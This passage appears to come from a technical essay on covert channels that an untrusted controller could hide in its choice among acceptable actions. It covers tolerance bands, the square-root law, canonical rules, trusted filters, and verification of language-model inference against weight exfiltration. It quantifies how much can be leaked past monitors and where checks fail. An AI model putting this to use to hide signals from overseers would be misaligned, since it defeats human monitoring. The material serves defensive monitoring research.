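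*Covert channels in stochastic cyber‐physical systems* (Lucia and Youssef, 2021) describes the arrangement closest to an untrusted controller. Malware in a networked controller changes the control logic and sends confidential information, such as the plant's parameters, to an eavesdropper who can intercept the sensor measurements. Random disturbances to the plant cause some symbols to arrive wrongly. But the controller also receives the measurements and can infer from them whether the message got through, while most senders would need a reply from the receiver. Lucia and Youssef demonstrated the channel only in a numerical example and proposed several defences.

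These papers mainly argue that such channels can exist and escape notice, and their bit rate is secondary. The level count can give a rough bit rate for a particular plant, but the owner has to measure the settling time and disturbances to use it.

The owner can also use the same physics. In *Wyner wiretap-like encoding scheme for cyber-physical systems*, a controller sends secret messages to the plant's own equipment by switching between two control laws that both keep the plant stable. An eavesdropper sees the same measurements but has a less accurate model of the plant, so he sometimes cannot tell which law produced the next state when the intended receiver can. The researchers tested this only in a numerical example. The example shows that the smallest readable step depends on the receiver's knowledge as well as his instruments, so an owner who estimates δ from a thermometer's precision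 may overestimate what an outsider can read and underestimate what an insider can.

### Detection inside the band

Lamshöft describes a general trade-off among a hidden channel's capacity, its robustness to disturbance and how hard it is to detect. Hiding more information degrades the carrier more, which makes the channel easier to detect. Repeating a message to protect it from noise either lowers the transmission rate or makes detection more likely.

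A pass-or-fail check on a tolerance band is as coarse as the score in Cartpole, so it cannot detect the degradation that a hidden signal causes inside the band. Only a monitor who looks at the pattern inside the band would see steps in the archive's temperature record that neither the weather nor the thermostat's switching points explain. To avoid this, the controller would have to use smaller or slower steps and send fewer bits.

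Lamshöft also reports that Mazurczyk and colleagues classify countermeasures as preventing a channel, eliminating it, limiting its capacity or detecting its use. All of these except general anomaly detection require the defender to identify the channel first. A tolerance band is easier to identify than most channels because the owner has written it into the specification. The owner can limit the channel's capacity by narrowing the band, or remove the freedom to choose by fixing the target at the centre. The tolerances of sensors and actuators, however, are in the manufacturers' data sheets, where a reviewer of the controller may not think to look.

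## Tighter performance specifications

An owner who lowers the tolerable loss V or narrows a tolerance band leaves the controller fewer acceptable actions. How much this lowers the capacity depends on how much slack there was to begin with. For the microscope with one axis and no penalty on motor effort, the LQG formula gives these rates at ten steps a second:

| Tolerable loss | Signal size relative to the drift | Bits per step | Bits a day |
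|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.5 | 432,000 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.069 | 59,000 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.0072 | 6,200 |
| 0.1% | 0.032 | 0.00072 | 620 |

Cutting the loss from 100% to 10% lowers the rate about sevenfold, and each further tenfold cut lowers the rate almost exactly tenfold. At a loss of 0.1%, which few owners would notice, the controller could still send 78 characters of text a day.

### Large slack and small slack

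Let r be the signal-to-noise ratio V/(J* + GΨ/B²), so that the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + r). Halving V halves r, which lowers the capacity by

½ log₂((1 + r)/(1 + r/2)).

The reduction can never exceed half a bit, and it is close to half a bit when r is large because the fraction inside the logarithm is then close to 2. When r is small, log₂(1 + r) is about 1.44r, so the capacity is about 0.72r and halving V halves it. For the microscope, reducing the loss from 100% to 50% lowers the rate from 0.5 to 0.29 bits per step, and reducing it from 1% to 0.5% lowers the rate from 0.0072 to 0.0036.

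Even a 1% loss can put a direction in the large-slack regime. When the penalty for rotating the microscope's stage was only 0.0001 per squared unit, a 1% loss allowed a rotation signal with r = 100, or 3.3 bits per step. Halving the loss to 0.5% leaves 2.8 bits. The owner would have to cut the loss to 0.0001% to bring rotation down to 0.0072 bits per step. Raising the penalty on rotation would have the same effect without tightening the standard for everything else.

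With several directions, halving V removes at most half a bit of capacity for each direction the signal uses. It never removes more than half of the total capacity either, because capacity is a concave function of V. This second limit also holds for a controller with a finite list of actions, such as the sender in the one-step game with rewards of 4, 3 and 0, if the owner checks its average cost.

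In the LQG model, the capacity reaches zero only when V is zero and every direction the receiver can see has a penalty.

Limiting the loss at each step can reduce hidden capacity more than limiting the average loss, but only for some controllers. In the one-step game, the second-best action is worse than the best by 1, so any per-step limit below 1 leaves only one permitted action and no capacity. The microscope has no such gap between its best action and the next. A limit of 1% on each step would prevent the controller from concentrating its permitted loss in one afternoon, but a signal that always moved the stage by the permitted 0.1 micrometres would still carry nearly 0.0072 bits per step.

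### Narrower bands

Halving the archive's band to 20 ± 0.25 °C leaves six of the eleven levels and lowers the rate by only a quarter, from 166 to 124 bits a day.

Even this overstates the benefit, because the room settles sooner after a smaller change. After a change across the narrower band, the room comes within 0.05 °C of its new temperature in 23 minutes instead of 30. A controller that changed the setting every 23 minutes could send about 162 bits a day, nearly as many as before.

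If the band were narrower than 0.1 °C, this receiver could distinguish only one level and so could receive no message. But a receiver with a thermometer ten times as precise could distinguish 11 levels in a band of 0.1 °C. The room would again need 30 minutes to settle closely enough for him to tell the levels apart, so he could receive the original 166 bits a day.

Disturbances make a narrow band more effective. If sunshine and open doors move the temperature by up to 0.1 °C either way, the original band has room for four distinguishable levels and the halved band has room for two. Halving the band therefore also halves the rate. With a band of ±0.1 °C, the controller must always aim at exactly 20 °C and has no slack left. But on a still night with the doors closed, the disturbances disappear and part of the slack returns.

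### Exact ties survive

Tightening a performance standard cannot remove an exact tie, because the tied actions perform equally well. The twelve identical pumps can meet a demand for five in 792 ways, and the choice carries 9.6 bits whether the owner tolerates a 10% loss or none.

The owner can break such ties by measuring the pumps more closely. Suppose meters show that the pumps cost from $10.00 to $10.11 an hour to run, in one-cent steps. The cheapest five then cost $50.10. A tolerance of 1% still allows all 792 combinations, since the most expensive costs only 35 cents more. A tolerance of 0.1% leaves 19 combinations, or 4.2 bits, and a tolerance of less than a cent leaves just one. A small tolerance can close the channel completely if the number of actions is finite and no two cost the same. But the owner has to know each pump's cost to within a cent, and the ranking will change as the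 pumps wear.

Two researchers at Purdue University measured the effect of stricter standards in tic-tac-toe. Ritchey and Rego (2012), in *Covert Channels in Combinatorial Games*, found that requiring perfect play could not bring the capacity of a player's moves down to zero. A poster that Ritchey and Rego (2013) presented under the same title compares three rules for deciding when a player looks suspicious:

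| What counts as suspicious | Player X, mean bits per game | Player O, mean bits per game |
|---|---|---|
| A stupid move | 7.455 | 6.650 |
| A level of optimality outside set bounds | 7.644 | 5.429 |
| Any non-optimal move | 7.489 | 4.326 |

O's capacity fell by about a third from the loosest rule to the strictest, while X's rose slightly. The rise is probably not meaningful, since the mean also depends on how the games happen to develop.

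The rules of tic-tac-toe may explain why the players differ. By convention X moves first, and it can open on any of the nine squares and still force at least a draw. O has fewer safe choices. If X opens in a corner, O must take the centre to avoid a forced loss. If X opens in the centre, O must take one of the four corners, and if X opens on a side, four of the eight replies are safe. If X is equally likely to open on any square, and a move counts as non-optimal when it worsens the result against perfect play, O's first reply can carry an average of 1.1 bits. It could carry 3 bits if all eight replies were allowed. The difference of 1.9 bits would account for most of the 2.3 bits that O lost.

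A stricter standard therefore works only on a player with few equally good moves. Random delays would not help when there are many. Murdoch and Zieliński note in their slides on the Connect-4 contest that such delays can reduce the capacity of a timing channel, even to zero, but do not change which move a player made.

Ritchey and Rego also reported in 2012 that a passive observer could not tell games with hidden messages from games without them, but their later results qualify this. In *Detecting Tic-Tac-Stego* (2014), they tested three kinds of detector on programs that hid messages in their play. A detector that compared features of the play with those of human games was more than 97% accurate against every program tested. If the observer could predict a program's style, a detector that counted rule violations was more accurate and needed fewer games.

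To build these detectors, Ritchey and Rego recorded 18,990 moves by people, who often played suboptimally and sometimes made stupid moves, so perfect play would have looked odd among them. The detectors succeeded by modelling normal behaviour, which a performance standard doesn't do. An owner could build such a model from an honest controller's log, but it would not help if the honest controller broke ties at random.

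### How long a small loss takes to notice

A standard only limits a controller if somebody can tell when it fails. Suppose the monitor of the microscope sees only the average cost. The cost at each step is the square of the stage's error, and under honest control these errors are independent and have a variance of J* = 1. The average cost over n steps then has a standard error (its typical random variation) of J*√(2/n). For a loss of V to equal two standard errors, the monitor needs

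n = 8(J*/V)²

steps. At a 1% loss this is 80,000 steps, or about 2.2 hours, by which time the controller could have sent about 570 bits.

If the monitor raises an alarm whenever the average over such a period exceeds J* by two standard errors, an honest controller will set it off about 2% of the time, and a controller with a 1% loss will escape it about half the time. To miss only 2% of the signalling controllers at the same false-alarm rate, the monitor has to watch four times as long, and about 2,300 bits could pass in that time.

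Each tenfold reduction in the loss makes the signal a tenth as fast, but the monitor takes a hundred times as long to notice the loss, so more bits can pass before he does. He needs 800 steps to notice a 10% loss, and about 55 bits could pass in that time. At 0.1%, he needs 8 million steps, or more than nine days, and about 5,800 bits could pass.

A specification of "no loss" therefore rules out only losses large enough for the owner's monitor to detect. If the monitor checks the average once a day, the smallest loss it can detect is about 0.3%, which leaves room for about 1,900 hidden bits a day. Checking the average once a week would lower that threshold to about 0.1% and the hidden rate to about 700 bits a day, but 5,000 bits could pass before the first check.

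### The square-root law

These totals grow with the square root of the time between checks, so a period four times as long allows only twice as many bits. Information theorists call this the square-root law of covert communication. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) proved it for radio signals in Gaussian noise in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*. In their setup, a sender, Alice, tries to send a message to a receiver, Bob, without a warden, Willie, detecting that she is transmitting.

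Willie can raise a false alarm, with probability α, or miss a real transmission, with probability β. If he ignored his data and guessed, α + β would be 1. Bash and colleagues proved that Alice can keep this sum as close to 1 as she likes and still send a number of bits proportional to √n in n steps. If the number of bits grows faster than √n, in the long run either Willie can detect her almost without error or Bob cannot decode the message reliably.

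The first half of the theorem requires Alice and Bob to share a long enough secret and Alice to know a lower bound on Willie's noise. Willie may know how they constructed their code, but not the secret. The second half holds even if Willie can only measure the average power of what he receives. In the microscope example, this measurement is the same calculation as the average cost.

Under the square-root law, the capacity in bits per step is zero, because √n/n approaches zero as n grows. This is consistent with the positive capacity that Chen and Gunduz found, because the owner has agreed to let their controller use its allowance V indefinitely, whereas Alice has to look as if she were sending nothing.

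Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, calculated the exact constant for a warden who first subtracts everything he can predict from what he observes. For large n, the largest hidden message has about

(σ₀²/(σ_B² ln 2))·√(δn)

bits. Here σ₀² is the variance of what remains after the warden's subtraction when nobody is signalling, σ_B² is the variance of the receiver's noise, and δ limits how different the warden's data may look with and without a signal. Setting δ to 0.02 is enough to keep α + β at 0.9 or more.

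If the monitor and the receiver both see only the microscope's position, both variances equal the drift's variance. The formula then gives about 190 bits for the first day and 1,900 for the first hundred days. With an agreed loss of 1%, the controller could send 620,000 bits in those hundred days.

The variance σ₀² depends on the monitor's records. If he also has the motor's commands, he can subtract the correct command, −Kx, at each step. Suppose his record of the commands has a typical error of 0.001 micrometres. Then σ₀² is a millionth of the drift's variance, and the largest hidden message shrinks by the same factor, to far less than one bit in a hundred days. At a 1% loss, the signal is typically a hundred times larger than the error in his record, so he can usually detect it in a single step instead of 80,000. With an exact record, he could detect any signal, and Bash and colleagues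 note that this kind of channel is impossible when the warden's view has no noise.

The law applies only if the monitor knows what normal operation looks like. If nobody knows the microscope's normal drift to better than 2%, no amount of data on its position alone will reliably reveal a 1% increase. Ahmadi and colleagues exclude such lasting uncertainty from their results, and cite earlier work in which this uncertainty sometimes let a sender maintain a steady rate undetected. The law can also fail to apply to a controller whose normal behaviour includes random choices.

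### What a tight specification costs

Tighter control usually requires more effort from the actuators. In the version of the microscope that penalises motor effort, the best controller corrects 62% of the error at each step. The average squared error is then 1.17, and the average squared command to the motor is 0.45. To achieve the smallest possible error, the controller has to correct the whole error at each step. The average squared error then falls by 15%, to 1, but the average squared command more than doubles, also to 1.

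An owner who wants to spare the motor has to check its effort as well as the stage's position. If he only requires the average squared error to stay below 1.17, a controller can correct every error in full and use the remaining 0.17 of allowed error for a signal that carries 0.11 bits per step.

A narrow band also makes equipment switch more often. The archive's thermostat let the temperature swing by 0.8 °C, which left a margin of 0.1 °C at each end of the band. With the same margins, a band of ±0.25 °C leaves a swing of 0.3 °C. Over such small ranges the temperature rises and falls at a roughly steady rate, so the heater would switch about 2.7 times as often and its relay would wear out sooner.

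The sensors must also be accurate enough to meet the specification. Chen and Gündüz give a formula for the lowest cost a controller can reach with noisy measurements. For the basic microscope, keeping the cost within 1% of what a perfect sensor would allow requires a position sensor with a typical error of no more than 0.1 micrometres, a tenth of the drift. A 0.1% limit requires an error of no more than 0.032 micrometres. A sensor that only just met either requirement would use up the whole tolerance, leaving an honest controller no margin. A receiver who can read the sensor's log also benefits from the better sensor.

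False alarms become more frequent when the owner lowers the limit without lengthening the period between checks. Suppose the monitor calculates the average cost every hour and raises an alarm if it is more than 1% above J*. An honest controller would exceed this limit by chance in about 9% of hours, or about twice a day. With a limit of 0.1%, it would do so in about 45% of hours, or about eleven times a day. Staff who have to investigate that many false alarms will probably stop taking them seriously.

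A tight specification can also make the controller less robust to errors in its model. A microscope controller that corrects the whole error at each step becomes unstable if the motor moves the stage more than twice as far as the model predicts, because each correction then overshoots by more than the original error. One that corrects 62% of the error at each step stays stable until the motor moves the stage 3.2 times as far as predicted.

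Normal changes in the plant can also cause a breach. If warm weather raises the variance of the drift by 2%, even a perfect controller fails a 1% specification, and the owner has to stop the microscope or raise the limit. If he raises the limit by 2% and forgets to lower it when the weather cools, the controller has about 3% of slack, enough to send 0.021 hidden bits per step.

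## Choosing the action by a fixed public rule

An owner can take away the controller's choice among acceptable actions without reducing the number of them. A *canonical rule* is a fixed, published procedure that picks exactly one action for each state of the public record. For example, any five of the twelve pumps can meet demand, which gives 792 combinations. If the rule requires the five lowest-numbered pumps, the other 791 combinations would still deliver the water, but the controller may no longer use them.

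### Three premises and a proof

The argument that a canonical rule stops hidden signals has three premises.

First, the public record Y contains everything the rule needs, and the controller cannot alter that record. If the rule divided work among the pumps using wear estimates that the controller wrote into the log, the controller could choose the pump by changing the estimates.

Second, the rule g gives exactly one action for every possible record. It even determines when each switch happens and the last digit of each command.

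Third, the monitor can confirm that an action equals g(Y), and he rejects every other action, including those that would work equally well.

As before, M includes any key the controller shares with the receiver. Suppose M is independent of the disturbances, such as the weather, opening doors and sensor noise. The first reading depends only on the disturbances, and so does the first action, which is a function of that reading. Each later reading adds only new disturbances to the effects of earlier actions. The whole history of readings and actions is therefore a function of the disturbances alone, so

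I(M; Y₁, U₁, …, Yₙ, Uₙ) = 0

for any number of steps n.

This result holds for every receiver, even one with better sensors or more computing time, because everything a receiver can observe in the plant is also a function of the disturbances. By contrast, the capacities of the microscope and the reaction wheels depended heavily on what the receiver could see.

If the message is about a disturbance, the proof needs a small change. Suppose the message is that somebody opened a door at noon. The heater comes on when the room cools, so a receiver can infer that the door opened. But the monitor's record already shows the cooling, so I(M;U|Y) is still zero. The receiver learns about the door through a side channel that any honest controller would also produce.

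### Making the action unique

An ordered tie-break suits choices from a list. The owner numbers the options, and the controller takes the first of those tied for the lowest cost. For the pumps, this means numbers 1 to 5. The rule could start from a different pump each day to spread the wear. When ten water filters are rinsed overnight, numerical order reduces the 3,628,800 possible orders to one.

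Near-ties need more care, because two computers may rank two pumps differently if the pumps' costs differ only in the tenth decimal place. The rule can avoid this by using costs from a published table in whole cents and breaking ties by pump number.

For continuous choices, the owner can add a small strictly convex term to the cost. A function is *strictly convex* if its value halfway between any two points is lower than the average of its values at those points. It cannot have two lowest points, because the point halfway between them, if allowed, would be lower still. The two power stations could split their 100-megawatt load in 61 ways in whole megawatts. Adding 0.001(p₁² + p₂²) to the hourly cost in dollars, where p₁ and p₂ are their outputs in megawatts, makes 50/50 the only best split.

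The added term slightly distorts the result when there is no tie to break. If a megawatt-hour costs $40.00 at the first station and $40.10 at the second, the cheapest split is 80/20. With the added term, the rule gives 75/25, which adds 50 cents an hour to a fuel bill of about $4,000.

This method does not work for pumps that can only be on or off. If 1 stands for a running pump and 0 for an idle one, the sum of squares is 5 for all 792 combinations, so the owner still needs an ordering to choose among them.

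Least-norm allocation applies the same idea to spare actuators by minimising a sum of squares. When the spacecraft needs a torque of 4 mN·m around the axis of wheel 1, the rule gives (3, 1, −1, 1) and z is zero. At 8 mN·m, the plain formula gives (6, 2, −2, 2), which is more than wheel 1 can deliver. Minimising the sum of squares within the 5 mN·m limits gives (5, 3, −3, 3), which is again the only solution. The owner should publish this minimisation problem rather than just the name of an allocation method, since Kirchengast and colleagues found that one common method can give different commands depending on how the designer set it up. An owner who wants the wheels to stay near half speed can instead publish a formula that calculates z from the logged wheel speeds.

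The microscope's rule, u = −Kx, has one exact answer, but two computers that both follow it correctly may give results that differ in the twelfth decimal place. If a monitor ignored such differences, those digits could carry a message to anyone who could read the commands. Rounding each command to the nearest 0.1 micrometres removes the digits and raises the average control cost by only about 0.08%. Two results that differ by a trillionth of a micrometre would then round to different commands about once in 100 billion steps, or once in 300 years at ten steps a second.

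The simplest rule for a tolerance band is to aim for the centre, which keeps the archive's target at 20 °C. The heater also needs a rule, because many switching patterns can keep a room close to 20 °C. A thermostat with published switching points on either side of the target provides one.

In each of these examples the rule leaves one action, and log₂ 1 = 0:

| Plant | Choices without a rule | Bits per choice | Rule | Bits with the rule |
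|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve pumps, five needed | 792 combinations | 9.6 | Five lowest numbers | 0 |
| Four reaction wheels, torque of 4 mN·m | 21 readable values of z | 4.4 | Least norm | 0 |
| Archive, 19.5 to 20.5 °C | 11 readable temperatures | 3.5 | Centre of the band | 0 |

### Unique ciphertexts and signatures

Cryptographers have proved a similar result for encryption software. *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014) considers an attacker who replaces a user's encryption program with one that leaks the user's key. Most encryption programs use random numbers, so each message has many valid encrypted forms (ciphertexts). The paper shows that the substitute program can leak the entire key by choosing among them, while its output looks normal even to a user who knows the key.

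They then considered encryption schemes with *unique ciphertexts*, in which the receiving program accepts at most one ciphertext for any given key, message and stage of the conversation. If the substitute program's output must always decrypt correctly, it has to match the honest program's output exactly, so the attacker's advantage in telling the two apart is zero. These schemes use a counter instead of random numbers to avoid encrypting a repeated message the same way twice, much as the office heating rule alternates between heaters by the hour.

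A deterministic encryption scheme does not necessarily have unique ciphertexts. The honest program may always produce the same output for a given input, but the receiving program might accept other outputs too, and a substitute program could use those to send hidden signals. Similarly, publishing a rule that selects pumps 1 to 5 does not stop a plant's controller from signaling through its choice of pumps if the monitor approves any five that meet the demand.

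Ateniese, Magri and Venturi extended this work to digital signatures in *Subversion-Resilient Signatures* (2015). They showed that for a broad class of signature schemes, a subverted program can leak the signing key even if each signature uses only a single random bit. Schemes with only one valid signature per message resist every subversion that always produces valid signatures.

This protection can fail if the program is allowed to misbehave on rare inputs. Ateniese and colleagues discuss a program that works correctly until it receives one secret message, and then outputs its key. A tester who doesn't know that message will almost certainly miss the fault. A controller could similarly follow the rule in every trial and depart from it only in a rare state of the plant, so the monitor has to keep checking after installation.

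### Preventing collusion in games

The same problem arises in games played over a network, where any of several players might be sending hidden signals. In online poker, the players' computers have to exchange encrypted messages to deal the cards fairly, and two cheats could hide information about their hands in the random parts of those messages without the other players being able to detect it. Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005) proved in *Collusion-Free Protocols* that this can be prevented.

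The solution by Lepinski and colleagues has two phases. All the random choices happen in the first, before anyone has a card to signal about. In the second, each computer can send only one message at each step without making the honest players abandon the game. Lepinski and colleagues call this property *verifiable uniqueness*. The first phase requires physical sealed envelopes, so that each player receives a secret that no accomplice could know in advance.

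If the rule uses a public seed, the plant can follow the same order of events by having someone other than the controller fix the seed before the controller has any information worth sending.

The players can still signal through their bets, since these are part of the game. Lepinski and colleagues also do not rule out physical signals such as coughing, winking or the precise timing of a message.

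The Connect-4 contest needed a rule for choosing among equally safe moves, but the defences Murdoch and Zieliński propose do not include one. They point out that organisers can prevent signalling through the timing of moves by releasing every move after a fixed interval longer than the maximum thinking time. An unambiguous move format stops programs from hiding extra information in how they write their moves, but neither measure affects which moves they choose.

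They also considered ways to reduce what players gain by colluding. One scheme repeatedly eliminates the lowest-scoring players, along with the points that others won against them. When they applied it to the contest's results, it eliminated all the programs whose main job was to lose, but left the designated winners tied with the best independent programs. Finally, they suggested having an expert look for players who were exceptionally unlucky or whose skill suddenly changed, though they noted that colluders who knew about this could adapt.

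Requiring programs to play the lowest-numbered column among equally safe moves would have closed the channel. But the organisers would have had to work out which moves were equally safe, and the contest would have tested the programmers' ideas less.

### Where to put the rule

The owner can leave the rule inside the controller and have the monitor check the log later. This covers every kind of slack, because the monitor compares the complete action with g(Y), and it adds no equipment or delay to the control loop. But it works only while the controller complies. If the monitor reads the log once a day, the pump controller could use all 792 combinations for a day and send 231 bits before anyone noticed.

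Another option is a *trusted allocator*, a small separate program that takes over the middle layer of the control software. The controller tells it only the total effect it wants, v, and the allocator chooses the individual commands by a canonical rule. The controller then cannot signal through ties between identical units or through the actuator null space. The commands can reveal no more than the request does:

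I(M;U|Y) ≤ H(v|Y).

Suppose the waterworks can meet its pressure limits with either five or six pumps. A controller that selects individual pumps can choose among 792 + 924 = 1,716 combinations and so send up to 10.7 bits. If it can only ask the allocator for a number of pumps, it has two choices and can send 1 bit. An allocator for the reaction wheels would set z, but the controller could still add a small signal to the total torque it requests. A trusted allocator also doesn't affect where a temperature sits in its tolerance band.

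A *trusted filter* lets the controller propose a complete action, then replaces it with the standard member of its equivalence class, the set of actions that the owner treats as interchangeable. If the controller proposes wheel torques of (2, 2, −2, 2), the filter calculates their total effect and sends (3, 1, −1, 1) to the wheels. The result is the same as with an allocator, but the controller's software doesn't have to change. The filter can also standardise choices that can't be expressed as a request for a total effect, such as the order of a night's rinsing.

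Equivalence classes must not overlap, which makes near-ties hard to group. If the filter treated any two temperatures within 0.25 °C of each other as interchangeable, 19.5 °C would be equivalent to 19.75 °C, 19.75 °C to 20 °C, and so on across the archive's whole band. The owner could instead divide the band into fixed intervals, but the controller could then signal by choosing an interval. The filter removes all the slack in the band only if it treats the whole band as one class, with 20 °C as the standard member.

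For the same reason, a filter that rounds the microscope's commands to the nearest 0.1 micrometres does not remove a signal that shifts them by a full 0.1 micrometres. If a 1% loss is tolerable, the controller can still send such a signal. To remove it, the filter would have to calculate −Kx from the logged position and discard the controller's proposed command.

Filters also need a policy for unacceptable proposals. Ateniese and colleagues designed a filter for signatures, called a "reverse firewall", that uses only public information. It replaces each valid signature with a random valid signature on the same message, and shuts down permanently if it ever receives an invalid one. They proved that a filter of this kind cannot work without such a shutdown. In a plant, a filter that rejected bad proposals one at a time would let the controller signal through the pattern of rejections. Since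 many plants cannot just stop, the filter could instead hand over permanently to a simple backup controller. The original controller could then signal only through whether and when the handover happens.

The owner can also combine these arrangements, for example by using an allocator for the spare actuators and later checks for the total effect.

### Whether the owner still needs the controller

If the monitor can compute g(Y), he could send the result directly to the actuators, and the controller would be unnecessary. This objection is correct when the rule is simple. Computing the right command for the basic microscope takes one multiplication, and a thermostat only has to compare the temperature with two numbers. An owner who distrusts complex software in such a plant should replace it with a small device that he can inspect.

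The untrusted software could still help to design the rule. In a large plant, solving the Riccati equation for Γ takes many steps, but anyone can check a proposed solution by substituting it into the equation. For the microscope with a penalty on motor effort, the software might propose 1.618, and the right-hand side is

1 + 1.618 − 1.618²/(1 + 1.618) ≈ 1.618.

The equation also has a negative solution, −0.618, which the checker has to reject because Γ measures a cost. This leaves one acceptable solution, so the software cannot use its choice of Γ to send a message.

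In other plants, a trusted computer may be too slow to control the plant in real time but fast enough to check the log overnight, or to check a random sample of actions. Suppose the monitor checks one pump dispatch in ten, chosen at random. A controller that chose freely among all 792 combinations would fail a check after about ten dispatches on average, and could send about 96 bits in that time. If the controller could predict which dispatches the monitor would check, it could follow the rule on those and signal on the others.

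### Certificates of optimality

For some problems, the monitor can confirm that an action is optimal with much less work than it took to find it. Take a linear program that minimises cᵀx subject to Ax ≥ b and x ≥ 0. The controller submits its solution x together with a second list of numbers, y, as a certificate. The monitor checks that x meets the constraints and that

y ≥ 0, Aᵀy ≤ c and bᵀy = cᵀx.

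If these conditions hold, no permitted solution has a lower objective value than x. For any permitted solution x′, Aᵀy ≤ c implies cᵀx′ ≥ yᵀAx′, and Ax′ ≥ b implies yᵀAx′ ≥ yᵀb, which equals cᵀx. The monitor can check the conditions with a few multiplications and comparisons, while solving the problem usually requires repeating calculations of that size many times.

For the two power stations, the certificate is just the number 40. If both pay $40 per megawatt-hour for fuel, every megawatt costs at least $40 an hour, so supplying the required 100 megawatts costs at least $4,000 an hour, however they split it.

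The same certificate proves that every split from 20/80 to 80/20 is optimal, because all of them cost $4,000, but it doesn't determine which one the controller must choose. A monitor who accepted any solution with a valid certificate would therefore still let the controller hide 5.9 bits in each choice, counting only splits in whole megawatts.

A second check can break the tie. Among all splits that cost $4,000, the rule might require the one with the smallest output from the first station. The second station can supply at most 80 megawatts, so the first must supply at least 20, which proves that 20/80 is correct. If the rule instead adds a small strictly convex term to the cost, the optimum is unique and one certificate is enough. That optimum is 50/50, where one more megawatt would add the same amount to the cost at either station, so shifting load in either direction would raise the total.

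Checking a least-norm allocation is just as easy. The commands have to produce the right total effect and contain none of the cancelling pattern. For the four wheels, this second condition is

u₁ − u₂ + u₃ − u₄ = 0.

The least-norm solution (3, 1, −1, 1) passes, since 3 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. The alternative (2, 2, −2, 2) gives −4 and fails, although it turns the spacecraft in exactly the same way. If a wheel has reached its limit, the monitor needs the certificate for the constrained problem instead.

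The certificate can itself be a channel if several lists y would prove the same solution optimal, so the controller should send it only to the monitor.

Integer problems such as unit commitment generally have no short certificate of optimality, because proving that no better schedule exists can take as much work as searching for one. The owner can still make the answer unique by not requiring it to be optimal. The rule could be to use the schedule that a named version of a published program produces with fixed settings after a fixed number of steps. A time limit would make the schedule depend on the computer's speed. The monitor has to repeat the whole calculation, but can do so after the market's deadline.

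### Re-running a language model

Research on language models has measured how much capacity remains when a monitor checks actions against a trusted computation. A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one using random-looking numbers computed from a seed. In principle, the prompt, the model and the seed together determine every token, so the sampling program is a canonical rule.

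In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who controls a server running such a model and wants to steal the model's weights, the numbers that define it, by hiding them in the choice of tokens. As a defence, the owner logs every prompt, response and seed, and a trusted server re-runs a random sample. This requires assumptions similar to those for a plant: the log is tamper-evident, the attacker cannot predict or influence the sample, and there are no side channels such as timing.

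The owner in this case already has everything needed to generate the text on trusted machines. He still benefits from using the untrusted server because checking text is faster than generating it. The server must generate tokens one at a time, whereas the verifier has the whole response and can process all positions at once. Rinberg and colleagues put the verifier's throughput at typically three to five times the server's for short texts.

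However, an honest server does not always produce the same token as the verifier. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals, and the processors that run language models change the order depending on their workload. These differences can decide a near-tie between two tokens. In the experiments, this left about 2% of tokens undetermined. The verifier therefore has to accept more than one token at some positions, and the leak at each position is at most log₂ of the number it accepts, as with tied actions in a plant.

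For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues reduced the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5% of what the responses could otherwise carry. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The false-positive rate is under 10⁻² in the paper's abstract but 10⁻²% in the main text, a hundred times lower. The researchers warn that an attacker might find prompts that produce more near-ties than the ordinary conversations they tested.

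One suggested improvement is for the server to use a fixed order, such as alphabetical order, to choose among several plausible tokens. This ordered tie-break should reduce the number of acceptable tokens, although rounding differences could still affect which tokens count as plausible.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), a follow-up involving one of the same researchers, tested how well a monitor can detect an attacker who uses the remaining slack. Honest servers disagreed with the verifier on 0.40% to 1.75% of tokens, depending on the model. Between 41% and 87% of complete responses contained at least one such mismatch, so an alarm at every mismatch would be useless.

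Rinberg and colleagues classified individual tokens as safe, suspicious or dangerous, but did not settle how to combine these judgements over time. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried the simplest policy, which raises an alarm at the first dangerous token. Against an attacker who did not know the seed, it missed every attack, and it raised an alarm on every honest stream of 250 responses. Their own method accumulates evidence across responses and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, as long as the prompts and equipment stay similar to those used for calibration. It detected all of these attacks, typically within 6 to 14 responses, and raised no false alarms.

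An attacker who knows the seed can deviate only at near-ties, where honest mismatches are common. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, such an attacker sent 0.03 bits per token over 250 responses undetected. On Qwen3-32B, the method caught every attack that sent slightly fewer bits per token, because honest mismatches were rarer and more concentrated in very close ties. At 0.03 bits per token, stealing a large model would take impractically long, but sending a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that checking can slow the theft of a whole model but does not protect small secrets.

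Many plants can avoid this remaining slack by using a rule that needs only integers, such as one that selects pumps by their number and their cost in whole cents. Every computer adds integers in the same way, so the monitor can treat any mismatch as a violation. If the control rule is a large neural network running on fast processors, the monitor faces the same rounding differences as the language-model verifier. Rounding the network's outputs to a coarse grid would make mismatches rarer, but the monitor would still have to accept both neighboring grid values whenever an output fell very close to the boundary between them.

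## What a fixed rule leaves open and what it costs

Pumps break down, so a rule to run the five lowest-numbered pumps has to count only the pumps that work. If the controller also reports the breakdowns, it can run any five pumps by reporting the other seven out of service. The monitor would compute g(Y) from the false list, find that the controller had followed the rule, and miss all 9.6 bits.

The proof behind the rule assumes that the controller cannot alter the record, that the rule fixes every detail of the action, and that the monitor rejects any other action. Each of these assumptions can fail in an ordinary plant.

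### Inputs the controller supplies

Limiting the number of breakdowns reduces this leak but doesn't close it. If the owner allows only one pump out of service at a time, the controller can run the usual five or replace any one of them with pump 6, which gives six combinations, or 2.6 bits. A receiver who can read the list of broken pumps could distinguish 13 lists, or 3.7 bits. Even one false breakdown in a 30-day month could carry 13 bits, because the controller can choose both the pump and the hour.

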